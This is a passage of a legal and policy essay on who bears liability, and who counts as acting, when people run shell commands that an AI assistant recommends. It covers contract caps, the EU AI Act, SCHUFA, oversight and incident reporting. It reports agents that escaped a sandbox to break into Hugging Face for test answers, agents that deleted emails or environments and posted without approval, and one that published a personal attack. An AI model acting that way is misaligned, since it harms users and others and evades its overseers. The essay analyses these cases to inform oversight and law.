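California allows some businesses, such as gyms, to exclude liability for injuries caused by ordinary negligence, which European consumer law would not permit. But in 1963 the California Supreme Court refused to let a hospital do so, because patients need medical care and have little power to bargain. If OpenAI invoked its cap against the former pastor who is suing over ChatGPT's health advice, he could cite that case. The designer's version of this argument would be weaker, since few people need an assistant to clear a disk as much as a patient needs a hospital.

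Strict liability could give the designer a better way around the cap. In 1964 the Supreme Court of California held that a car dealer could not use its sales contract to escape strict liability for an accident caused by defective brakes. If a court accepted that the assistant was a product and the files were property, the designer could argue that the provider could not use its terms to escape strict liability either.

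### The customer and the indemnity

The customer never agreed to the provider's terms, and a contract does not normally bind people who were not party to it. The cap, the "as is" clause and the duty to arbitrate therefore do not apply to the customer's claim. Anthropic's cap covers only its liability "to you", meaning the user. The customer's obstacle is tort law, under which courts may refuse to compensate a purely financial loss.

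An employer may be in a similar position if an employee uses a personal account at work. The provider would argue that the employee accepted the terms on the company's behalf, but an employee who uses a chatbot the company has banned probably has no authority to do that.

If the customer recovers money from the provider, an indemnity may let the provider reclaim it from the designer. Anthropic requires its American users to cover claims, losses and reasonable lawyers' fees arising from their use of the service. OpenAI asks this only of a "business or organization", which may or may not include a designer working alone. Courts often interpret an unclear clause against the company that wrote it. Treude found that Replit asks users to cover any loss it suffers because of their use of its platform, whereas Cursor's indemnity covers unauthorised use, breaches of law or other people's rights, and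 content the user submits.

Suppose again that the provider is 40% at fault, that pure comparative fault applies and that a court would compensate the customer. The designer has paid $20 a month for at least a year. If the caps and indemnities hold but the complete exclusions do not, the $12,000 divides as follows, before legal costs.

| Terms that apply | Provider bears | Designer bears |
| --- | --- | --- |
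| None | 4,800 | 7,200 |
| OpenAI's cap, without the indemnity | 1,840 | 10,160 |
| OpenAI's cap and indemnity | 240 | 11,760 |
| Anthropic's cap and indemnity | 120 | 11,880 |

Legal costs could make the designer's position much worse. If the provider spent 20,000 defending itself against the customer, it could try to reclaim that from the designer as well. The indemnity sets no limit on how much the designer might owe, because the cap applies only to the provider's liability to the designer.

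California courts usually interpret an indemnity clause that does not mention the protected party's own negligence as excluding harm that party actively helped to cause. Anthropic's clause mentions the user's gross negligence but not Anthropic's own negligence. A court could decide that supplying a model that wrote a faulty command was active negligence, and refuse to make the designer pay for the harm. The indemnity would be easier to enforce if Anthropic had done nothing wrong, for example if the designer had deliberately deleted a rival's files and the rival sued everyone involved.

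### The case for these terms

Anthropic tells users that it would not offer its services on these terms without the limits on its liability. The invented rate used earlier gives that claim some support. At an expected loss of $0.12 per command, someone who runs 500 commands a month would create an expected loss of $60. If the provider were liable for 40% of that, it would owe an average of $24 a month on a $20 subscription.

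A provider also cannot charge more for riskier commands when it doesn't know what is on the user's disk. The same command might delete a few temporary files on one computer and the only copy of a company's accounts on another. The user knows more about what is at stake, and can make a backup or buy insurance. Without a liability cap, people who use the assistant for recipes would help pay for the losses of people who run deletion commands on important machines.

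Critics can reply that a cap only shifts the loss from a company that can spread it over millions of subscribers to the few people who suffer it. It also gives the provider less reason to prevent mistakes, since a faulty command costs it at most a few months' fees per user. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to private users in Europe without a cap, so the cap can't be essential to offering the service, although perhaps few European users sue.

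Many people who paste commands cannot read them, which is a more basic objection to the duty to evaluate output. Pandit and colleagues recommend that consumer authorities investigate whether people can realistically meet the responsibilities these contracts give them.

A fairer contract could divide the risk according to what each side knows. The provider would be liable for mistakes in the command, such as missing quotation marks, up to a cap high enough to cover an ordinary household's loss. The user would be responsible for what was on the disk and for keeping a backup. The designer's loss involved both kinds of mistake, so a court would still have to divide it.

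## Whether running the command yourself counts as human oversight

The providers' terms make users responsible for checking a command but give them little help in doing so. By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires providers to build the systems it classes as high-risk so that a person can supervise them. Organisations using these systems must choose someone capable of that supervision. Coding assistants mostly fall outside these rules, but the rules describe human oversight in more detail than most laws do, and they help to show whether the designer was overseeing the assistant or merely running what it recommended.

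A person is present if the command cannot run without them, and the designer clearly was. Human oversight is supervision by a person who can understand, question and stop what an AI system does. Organisations often treat a person's presence as proof of oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies the law. Farrag and Saber cite Romanchuk and Bondar's term for a similar habit in software, "ritual review", in which a reviewer's decision to approve or reject a change no longer depends on understanding it.

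### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's official online text, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions particularly for systems that recommend decisions to people. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

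Those last powers do little against a deletion command. No command reverses `rm`, and interrupting it halfway leaves a folder with some of its files missing, which is hardly a safe state. Any real oversight of the designer's command therefore had to happen before the designer ran it.

The AI Act calls anyone who uses an AI system in their work a deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This suits a company with staff to choose from, but a freelancer would have to assign the oversight to themselves. The amended text, reproduced by Osborne Clarke (2026), exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from deployer duties. The exemption would not apply to the designer, who was clearing out client projects.

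### Why these duties rarely reach coding assistants

Most high-risk AI systems are classed that way because of the uses their providers intend. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can get a loan. It does not list writing shell commands, and Farrag and Saber found nothing in the Act's classification that makes coding agents high-risk.

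Even an assistant that helps to run important infrastructure will usually fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude tools that only support or inform the people running the infrastructure, such as an AI that works with a technical guide for network maintenance. An AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk because it directly protects people and equipment.

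General-purpose assistants are a possible exception. If a provider presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft would treat those uses as part of the assistant's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. The assistant that wrote the designer's command could therefore count as high-risk because employers can use it to rank job applicants. The draft is not binding, and the Commission was inviting comments until July 2026.

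Under the draft, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category simply by requiring a person to take part, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. The draft therefore gives little weight to the defense, sometimes raised by providers, that a person always makes the final decision. A system that only does preparatory work may qualify for an exemption, but one that makes a specific recommendation about a case, such as a command to run, does not, because the Commission considers its role decisive.

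The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to begin. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Employers already have a more modest duty to take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with AI systems, whether or not those systems are high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A company whose employees paste an AI assistant's commands into its servers should at least teach them that the assistant may never have had access to those servers.

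### When a recommendation counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company might expect Article 22 not to apply if a human makes the final decision.

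The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a version of that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A woman could not get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held and demanded that it erase some. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

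Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The Court held that "decision" was broad enough to include the calculation of a score, which the agency did automatically. As for the effect, the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer whose score was too low. The Court concluded that when a score plays a determining role in granting credit, producing the score is itself a decision.

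The Court also worried about a gap in the law. If the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would not have to explain the logic behind it, and the bank generally couldn't because it wouldn't know the logic. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the ruling extended Article 22 to companies that generate a score for somebody else to use.

An AI provider would defend itself against the designer much as SCHUFA did, by saying that it only supplied some text and the designer decided what to do with it. But if people run almost every command they receive, the provider's role in the outcome looks much like the credit agency's. The designer could argue that what to delete was really decided when the assistant wrote the command, and that pressing Enter only carried out that decision.

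But Article 22 itself does not cover the designer's command. It protects people from automated decisions about them, and deleting a folder does not involve assessing anyone. The family photos are personal data, but the assistant drew no conclusions about the people in them. The rule might apply if an administrator asked an assistant to review employees' login records and write a script locking out anyone who looked suspicious. If the administrator ran the script without reading it, a worker who lost access could argue that the AI had already made the decision.

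The ruling is limited even as an analogy, because the Court relied on a factual finding about how banks used the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Nobody has comparable evidence about pasted commands, since the high approval rates come from coding agents.

The designer could also see the whole command on the screen, whereas the bank could not see how SCHUFA had reached its score. The designer's problem was a lack of knowledge, which a clearer explanation could have fixed.

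SCHUFA also does not cover how to divide a loss. Article 22 determines whether an automated decision is lawful and what the company must explain. The Court did not clear the banks of responsibility for refusing loans. So even if a court treated the AI's writing of the command as a decision, the designer's decision to run it would still matter.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text under discussion among member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed on their position on the wider reform in October, according to *Digitaler Omnibus* from the German news site netzpolitik.org, but the reform is not yet law.

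### Five questions about the person at the keyboard

These rules suggest five questions to ask about anyone who runs an AI's command, though no court has adopted them as a test. Did the person understand what the command would do? Did they have the relevant facts about the machine? Did they have enough time, a real alternative to running the command, and the authority to refuse?

The questions about understanding and authority come almost directly from Articles 14 and 26. The question about facts draws on the Commission's draft guidelines, which in one context require "proper" human review and define it as meaningful and comprehensive. In that context, a system should also supply information about a discrepancy instead of just flagging it. The question about time rests on a reasonable reading of "necessary support" in Article 26. The question about alternatives is included because the power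 to disregard an output is of little use to someone who has no other way to do the job.

Understanding a command means knowing what it will do, not how it works. The designer needed to know that this line would delete `/data/client`, but not why a shell splits a line at a space. A stricter standard would be unreasonable, since hardly anyone understands how all the software they use works.

The designer can be compared with two other people. One is an experienced administrator who does a dry run, which shows what a command would affect without changing anything. The other is an employee who has to approve or send back fifty AI-written commands an hour.

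| Question | Administrator | Designer | Employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understood the effect? | Yes | No | For some commands |
| Had the relevant facts? | Yes, after the dry run | No, but could have looked | Often only the command itself |
| Had enough time? | Yes | Yes | 72 seconds each on average |
| Had a real alternative? | Yes | Yes, such as deleting the files by hand | Only if commands can wait |
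| Had authority to refuse? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps only on paper |

`rm` has no dry-run option, but the administrator can replace `rm -rf` with `printf '%s\n'`, which prints each target on its own line and deletes nothing. The designer's command would print two lines where there should be one. The administrator can then list the contents of `/data/client` and find the current work. The rest of the command has to stay as the assistant wrote it, because putting quotation marks around the path would test a different command. A dry run can go out of date if somebody saves new files in the folder before the real deletion.

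The administrator is overseeing the assistant, though that does not guarantee a good result.

The designer had time, alternatives and full authority over the disk, and was free to stop at any moment. But running the command was not oversight, because the designer did not understand it and had not looked at the folder. The designer still bears some blame, since not knowing what was in the folder was largely their own fault. The assistant's false description was partly to blame for the designer not understanding the command.

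Whether the employee is overseeing the commands depends on how many of them take long to check. Seventy-two seconds is enough to check a command that lists files. Suppose checking a deletion properly takes three minutes. If ten of the fifty commands are deletions, they take up half the hour, leaving 45 seconds for each of the other forty. If twenty are deletions, they take up the whole hour, leaving no time to check the other thirty. An employer who set that quota would know, or should know, that some of the commands were approved without a proper check.

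A manual that says staff may reject any command the AI recommends gives them little authority if every rejection counts against their quota. If an employee working under that quota runs a recommended command and it deletes a client's files, the employer's choice of quota is better evidence of carelessness than the employee's decision to run the command.

### Pasting compared with approving

Pasting a command takes more effort than answering an approval prompt, and before running it the user can edit it, test it on spare files or show it to someone else. These opportunities for oversight are the provider's best reason for treating a copy-paste workflow as safer than an agent that asks for permission.

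A user can copy and run a command without thinking about what it does. Copying a command that deletes a folder takes the same movements as copying one that prints the date. If the copied text ends with a line break, some terminals also run it as soon as the user pastes it, so the user can't edit it there first.

A person who reads a good approval prompt may understand a command better than someone who carefully pastes a line they cannot read. The prompt appears just before the command runs, and an agent with access to the disk can show which files the command would remove. A chat assistant would have to ask the designer to list the folder first.

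Farrag and Saber distinguish between whether a mechanism requires a check and whether a person carries it out. An approval prompt requires a person to answer, but they may answer without checking anything. Pasting a command into a terminal requires neither a check nor an answer, because the terminal accepts whatever the user enters. Neither approving nor pasting leaves a record of what the person understood.

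### Blame without control

A person in this position can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. As Farrag and Saber summarise Elish's idea, the nearest human operator absorbs responsibility for a failure despite having had limited control over it. The blame then does not reach the technology or the company behind it.

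The first jury in the Johnson Hill crash may have done something like this when it blamed only the crew, even though their chart left out the hill. The employee who approves fifty commands an hour is a clearer example. The employer sets the pace and the AI writes the commands, but the employee is recorded as approving them.

The idea of a moral crumple zone fits the designer less well, because the designer was free to decide whether to run the command. It is therefore fair to hold the designer responsible for part of the loss. The terms of service come closer to creating a moral crumple zone, because a liability cap and an indemnity together could leave the designer with almost the whole loss even if the provider was partly at fault.

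There is still a serious case for holding users responsible. People who expect someone else to be held responsible may stop making backups or checking what they delete. If the assistant's mistake always excused the designer, the safety of the customer's files would depend entirely on a provider that doesn't know the customer exists.

This argument is strongest when the files belong to somebody else. People already have a good reason to protect their own photos, and the designer's own 8,000 loss would hurt with or without a legal rule. But without liability, the designer might not bear the loss of the customer's files.

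Holding people responsible encourages only the care they are able to take. The threat of paying 12,000 might persuade the designer to keep a backup or list the folder's contents, but the designer still would not know how to recognise an unquoted space. The threat might not even lead to more careful reading, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of incidents or worrying practices reported reviewing less closely.

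### Making the check a real one

Assistants that rarely make mistakes are harder to supervise. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people trust accurate systems more and so are less likely to notice when one fails. Suppose, for illustration, that one assistant writes one harmful command in every 1,000 and its users catch half of them. The harm then occurs once in 2,000 commands. A better assistant writes one in every 10,000, but its users have relaxed and catch only a tenth of them, so the harm occurs about once in 11,000. The better assistant is still much safer, but its users contribute very little to that safety. A low accident rate therefore does not prove that anyone is overseeing the assistant.

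Providers could therefore interrupt users only for risky commands such as deletions. The compliance guide *EU AI Act human oversight* recommends adding a deliberate extra step to consequential actions. Before allowing a deletion, an interface could ask the user to type the name of each target. The designer would have had to type `/data/client`, a real folder but not the one they had asked about.

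A preview would show the user what the command would affect. Even without access to the disk, a chat interface could split the line as a shell does and show that it has two targets. An agent with disk access could add how many files each target contains and when they were last changed. Seeing "3,000 files, last changed yesterday" would probably have alarmed the designer far more than any general warning about AI mistakes. A preview can't always list the targets, though, because some commands determine them only when they run.

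Users also need a plain statement of what the command will do. The explanation the designer received described the request instead of what the command would do. A provider should base the explanation on the finished command, preferably using a separate program, because a model that has just made a mistake may repeat it when describing its work. The same compliance guide recommends testing explanations on the people who will do the overseeing. For a general assistant, that includes people who have never used a terminal.

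A second person should review the riskiest commands. For systems that identify people remotely by features such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A company could similarly require a second administrator to approve any command that deletes a client's data. That administrator would also need time and a preview of the command's effects, because without them the approval would be a formality.

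A home user has no second administrator to check a command. A reviewing AI can do part of that job, and Anthropic's reviewer blocked far more of the dangerous test commands than the human testers refused. This safeguard is useful, but it is not human oversight, and a reviewer built on the same model as the AI that recommended the command may miss the same problems. The reviewer could stop the designer's command and explain that it would delete a second folder, leaving the designer to decide what to do.

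## Whether the result counts as the AI system's action

Running a command without understanding it is not oversight, but that doesn't mean the AI deleted the designer's files, since the designer ran the command. A court deciding on compensation can largely avoid the question of whose action it was, because it can divide the loss between the adviser and the person who acted. Regulators and researchers often have to answer it to decide whether to count an event as an AI incident.

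The answer affects what companies have to report, which dangers they plan for, and how they test for safety. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most powerful AI models, requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. Part of the law's definition of that risk depends on whether a person was supervising the model. A developer that counts only what a model does by itself will test it by itself and learn little about what happens when people follow the model's instructions.

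### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on a company forum. The agent was supposed to show its answer only to the engineer, but it posted the answer publicly without approval. An employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they had no permission to view. The AI Incident Database's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), a copy of The Verge's report, adds that Meta rated the event SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

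The agent wrote bad advice and published it. Nobody approved the publication, so that was the agent's own act. The employee then did whatever exposed the data. The Verge does not specify whether the employee ran a command or changed a setting, but as in the designer's case, an AI wrote the instructions and a person carried them out. If the agent had kept its answer private, the engineer might have noticed the mistake, or might have passed it on.

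Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that "no user data was mishandled". Clayton said the agent took no technical action beyond posting inaccurate advice, which a person could also have done. A disclaimer in the footer identified the answer as a bot's, and the employee's own reply in the thread showed that the employee knew this. Clayton added that the engineer who acted on the advice could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks.

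Much of this is fair. If a colleague had posted the same advice, hardly anyone would say that the colleague had exposed the data. But Meta would presumably still want to know why the colleague had posted it, even if somebody else could have made the same mistake. The Verge also pointed out that a person might have tested the advice further before sharing it. The disclaimer bears on whether the employee was careless, but the AI's behaviour can belong in the record of the accident either way.

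Such a record can easily omit the human step. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in a public monitor run by the OECD, classes the event as an "AI Incident" because harm had occurred. It describes AI systems acting autonomously and without authorisation, and never mentions that an employee followed the agent's advice. It also calls the agent OpenClaw, an open-source product that Meta had only compared its own agent to. An AI wrote the entry's reasoning, and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

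A month earlier, a Meta employee had asked an actual OpenClaw agent to sort through her inbox, and it deleted emails without permission. In that case, no person carried out the harmful step.

### Two outages that Amazon called user error

Amazon has blamed user error for two outages in which people apparently played quite different roles. The earlier one, in December 2025, lasted 13 hours and interrupted a service that shows customers what they are spending on AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, anonymous employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding assistant, Kiro, was working autonomously when it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". If that account is right, this was automatic execution.

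Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a faulty set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon did not say in its reply what Kiro did, and a misconfigured role would explain only why it was possible to delete the environment, not the decision to delete it.

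The second case came in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. One locked shoppers out of the checkout and their accounts for six hours, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Although a person had acted on an AI's advice, as at Meta, Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI".

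Amazon has a point, since an engineer who read the old wiki page directly might have made the same mistake. But someone who opened the page might have seen how old it was.

Journalists who saw Amazon's internal documents reported that one, prepared for a meeting about the outages, had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. This may not contradict Amazon's denial, which covers a few recent outages, while the document described a longer period. "GenAI-assisted" could also include advice an engineer followed as well as code an AI wrote.

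"User error" may fairly describe who was to blame without settling who acted. The engineer whose website Claude Code erased took the blame for the deletion, though the agent had carried it out. Nolan reports that he told readers he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and execute the changes itself.

### What the legal definitions cover

Under the EU's AI Act, a tool can be an AI system even if it doesn't run anything itself. Article 3(1), in the current text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems that infer from their input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can influence physical or virtual environments. The command the system gave the designer was both content and a recommendation, so it was the system's output, but that does not make the deletion the system's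 act.

The Act's definition of a serious incident comes closer to covering the deletion. Article 3(49) covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including death, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of an AI that misreads a medical image, leading a physician to make a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. The AI's error counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. A faulty command that an AI recommends and a person runs fits the same pattern.

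The draft excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users", but includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines in terms of foreseeable human behaviour. It is foreseeable that a user will run a command without checking it. That would be harder to argue if the assistant had told the user to run the command only on a test machine and they ran it on a live server.

Other limits would exclude most pasted commands. The draft applies to high-risk systems, and coding assistants are rarely high-risk. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The harm must also be serious. For property, the factors are whether the loss is permanent and whether it affects someone's livelihood, so the designer's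 client work might qualify if data counts as property. Breaches of fundamental rights must be significant and on a large scale. Two hours of internal access at Meta might therefore not qualify, even though the word "indirectly" covers the employee's part.

California's definition of catastrophic risk treats human involvement differently depending on the kind of incident. *California SB 53* (ETO AGORA, 2025) defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident can count if the model contributes by "providing expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, even though a person carries out the steps. A cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human had committed it, counts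 only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

Suppose an unskilled attacker uses an assistant to wreck a power company's network and causes more than $1 billion in damage. If an agent carries out the attack after one instruction, California's definition probably covers it. If the attacker pastes in each command, the developer can argue that a person intervened at every step. The best reply is that someone who cannot understand the commands has not meaningfully intervened, but the law doesn't define "meaningful". The AI Act's term "indirectly" could cover both cases. If the same attacker had instead followed the assistant's instructions for making a nerve agent, human oversight would not matter under California's definition.

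One possible reason for the difference is that lack of expertise is a major obstacle to making such weapons, so advice alone adds a lot of danger. The same may now be true of large cyberattacks.

According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" exactly as California's SB 53 does. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and the highest threshold is the same 50 casualties or $1 billion. California's wording on human oversight therefore probably limits what developers must report in New York as well.

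For most accidents, though, the size of the harm will determine whether the law requires a report, before the question of who ran the command comes up. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. No person ran those commands, but Arnold and Llerena still doubt that the state laws required OpenAI to report the break-in. Nobody was injured, and the remaining category of reportable incident requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. They propose that reporting should depend instead on how much the government and the public would learn from an event. Under that standard, a series of outages caused by people following an AI's advice might well be worth reporting.

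According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), the EU's rules did cover the break-in, and OpenAI disclosed it to the European AI Office. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A company's answer could depend on whether it counts accidents in which somebody followed its model's advice.

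### Counting whoever runs the command

The simplest rule is that an event is the AI's action only if the AI executed the harmful step. Meta's reply comes close to this view. The rule is easy to apply because we can usually find out whether a person or a program started a command. It also keeps lists of AI incidents from including every wrong answer that someone acted on, and it takes into account that the person had a last chance to refuse.

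But the rule can classify the same mistake differently depending on who runs the command. The deletion is a human act if the designer pastes the faulty line, but the AI's act if an agent built on the same model runs it and deletes the same files. A provider could also improve its safety record without making anyone safer, by making users paste commands that its agent used to run.

The rule can also be unfair to the AI's provider. If someone writes a destructive script and tells an agent to run it unchanged, the deletion would count as the AI's action, even though that person made every choice that matters.

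By this rule, Amazon's phrase "user error" fits the March outage, in which an engineer carried out the change, but not the December outage if Kiro itself deleted the environment.

### Counting the system that chose the steps

Another view is that the event should be attributed to whatever chose the harmful step. The assistant decided how to delete the temporary files, and the mistake was in that decision. Anyone trying to prevent another accident needs to know this, but it would be missing from a record based on who ran the command. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in SCHUFA, when it treated a credit score as a decision because banks almost always followed it. Under this view, the record would include the Meta exposure and both Amazon outages, provided the reports of what Kiro did are right.

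Counting the result as the AI system's action may make that category too broad. If an AI suggested a bad recipe and somebody cooked it, the result would count as the AI's action. The designer also made choices, including the goal and the folder, and knew what was on the disk. If the assistant had offered three commands and the designer had picked one, it would be unclear who chose the step. When a criminal asks an assistant for instructions and follows them, calling the result the AI's attack draws attention away from the criminal.

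*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after the Hugging Face break-in, applies a similar idea to legal liability. Anyone who deploys a model would be liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. The post uses "deployer" to mean whoever runs the model, usually the provider, whereas the AI Act uses the term for the business user. The law would treat OpenAI as if the company itself had hacked Hugging Face. The proposal also covers criminal liability. Where a crime requires intent, a court would look for that intent in the AI.

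The argument for liability without fault is that the party best able to prevent harm should not be able to escape liability by following bureaucratic procedures. One commenter adds that negligence liability can discourage a company from investigating its own models, because evidence that it knew of a risk could be used against it. Liability without fault removes that disincentive.

Other commenters were unconvinced. One accepted that a dog's owner should pay the medical bills when the dog bites someone, but thought it "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Another pointed out that prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single offence by an ordinary employee, so the proposal would treat an AI more severely than the employee it is compared with. Commenters also worried that companies would become too cautious or hide behind disclaimers.

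The proposal leaves open which action the provider would be responsible for when a person pastes and runs a command from an AI. The post compares an AI to an employee, and an employee who writes a faulty command for a customer has given bad advice but has not deleted anything. On that reading, the provider would be responsible for the advice, and the designer's claim would depend on the ordinary rules about careless advisers.

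### Judging each step by who chose it and who could have stopped it

Yao proposes that courts classify the harmful step instead of the whole incident. They would ask whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a traceable chain of smaller aims connected that goal to the step, whether the step was within the permissions granted, and whether the system took a high-risk step without asking for confirmation.

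One of Yao's examples is a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had given it the lawful goal of finding bugs, proposing fixes and blogging about the work. The attack had no basis in those instructions, and the agent published it without review. The operator may be responsible for giving the agent so much freedom, even though the operator did not choose the attack.

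Yao designed these questions for liability, and they suit an agent better than a chat assistant, because a person who pastes a command always appears to have confirmed it. For pasted commands, it is more useful to ask who chose the step and who could realistically have stopped it, given what they knew. At Meta, the agent chose to publish, and the company could have built in a barrier to prevent it. The agent also chose the content of the advice, but the employee chose to follow it and could have checked it first.

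This approach takes longer than the others and needs better records. With an agent, one company often controls the whole log, and Yao would let a court draw conclusions against that company if parts were missing. When a user pastes commands, the provider has the conversation and the user has the terminal, so neither has the full record. The approach also doesn't produce a single total. A database could solve that by recording separately who chose the harmful step and who carried it out. The AI Incident Database nearly does this in its title for the Meta case, where it writes that the agent "Reportedly Gave Advice That Allegedly Exposed Sensitive Data".

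### One pasted command and a session of forty

Suppose the designer later asks the assistant to get a backup program working. The first command fails, so the designer pastes the error message into the chat and receives another command. This goes on for forty commands, and after the first request the designer adds nothing but error messages. The thirty-first command deletes a folder of a customer's files, which the assistant mistook for the remains of a failed installation.

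| Way of counting | The single command | The forty-command session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whoever runs the command | The designer's act | Forty acts by the designer |
| The system that chose the steps | The assistant's act | The assistant's act |
| Each step, by choice and control | Shared: the assistant chose the line, and the designer could easily have looked first | Mostly the assistant's, though the designer could still have stopped |

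The session shows the weakness of looking only at who runs the command. A short program could have run each command and sent back the error, and the assistant would have written the same forty commands. Coding agents work in roughly this way. If the deletion would have been the AI's act had a program run the commands, it seems artificial to call it purely human because a person copied them.

Unlike a piece of software, the designer could still have recognised the folder's name or given up after the tenth error. Going on for forty rounds without understanding any of them may even be more careless than running one bad command. Carelessness is a reason to make the designer bear part of the loss, but it does not show that the designer chose to delete that folder.

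By the thirty-first command, the assistant had received thirty error messages, some of which probably described the machine, so the provider had a weaker excuse that the assistant couldn't see what was on it. The designer was probably less careful by then, as Anthropic's testers seem to have become after many approval prompts.

The answer can change within one session. If the designer had written halfway through, "the old files are in that folder, delete them", the choice of folder and any mistake about its contents would have been the designer's.

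The reported rate of harm also depends on whether it is counted per command or per session. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and the errors are independent, a session of 40 commands has about a 4% chance of containing at least one harmful command. A provider could report the same assistant as producing one harmful command in 1,000 or one bad session in 25.

### Testing assistants with a person at the keyboard

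The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in measured what OpenAI's agents could do by themselves. Such a test is quite informative about the forty-command session, because test software could do most of what a user who only relays errors does. It is less informative about a single command, which a person might catch, misunderstand or run in the wrong place. Providers sell chat assistants to people who will run the recommended commands themselves, so they should test them with people too.

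Some researchers already run "uplift studies" for biological weapons, which compare how well people perform with and without an AI's help. This is the obvious way to measure the "expert-level assistance" in California's definition.

Lit and colleagues' experiment with deliberately bad advice is the closest example for ordinary computer tasks, but it tested the people more than the chatbot. In Anthropic's experiment, people approved an agent's actions instead of carrying out instructions themselves.

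Harmful commands are too rare for a small trial to measure. If 100 people each ran 40 commands and one command in 1,000 was harmful, researchers would expect only four harmful commands. Splitting the measurement into two parts would be cheaper. First, a program that obeys every instruction could run many thousands of commands on disposable machines to show how often the assistant writes a harmful one. People could then work through a smaller set of tasks with harmful commands planted in them. If they ran 85% of the planted commands, an assistant that wrote one harmful command in 1,000 would cause about 0.85 accidents per 1,000 commands.

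The participants should include both administrators and people who have never used a terminal. They would also need something to lose. Researchers can't ethically risk family photos, but they could pay a bonus for every file that survives.
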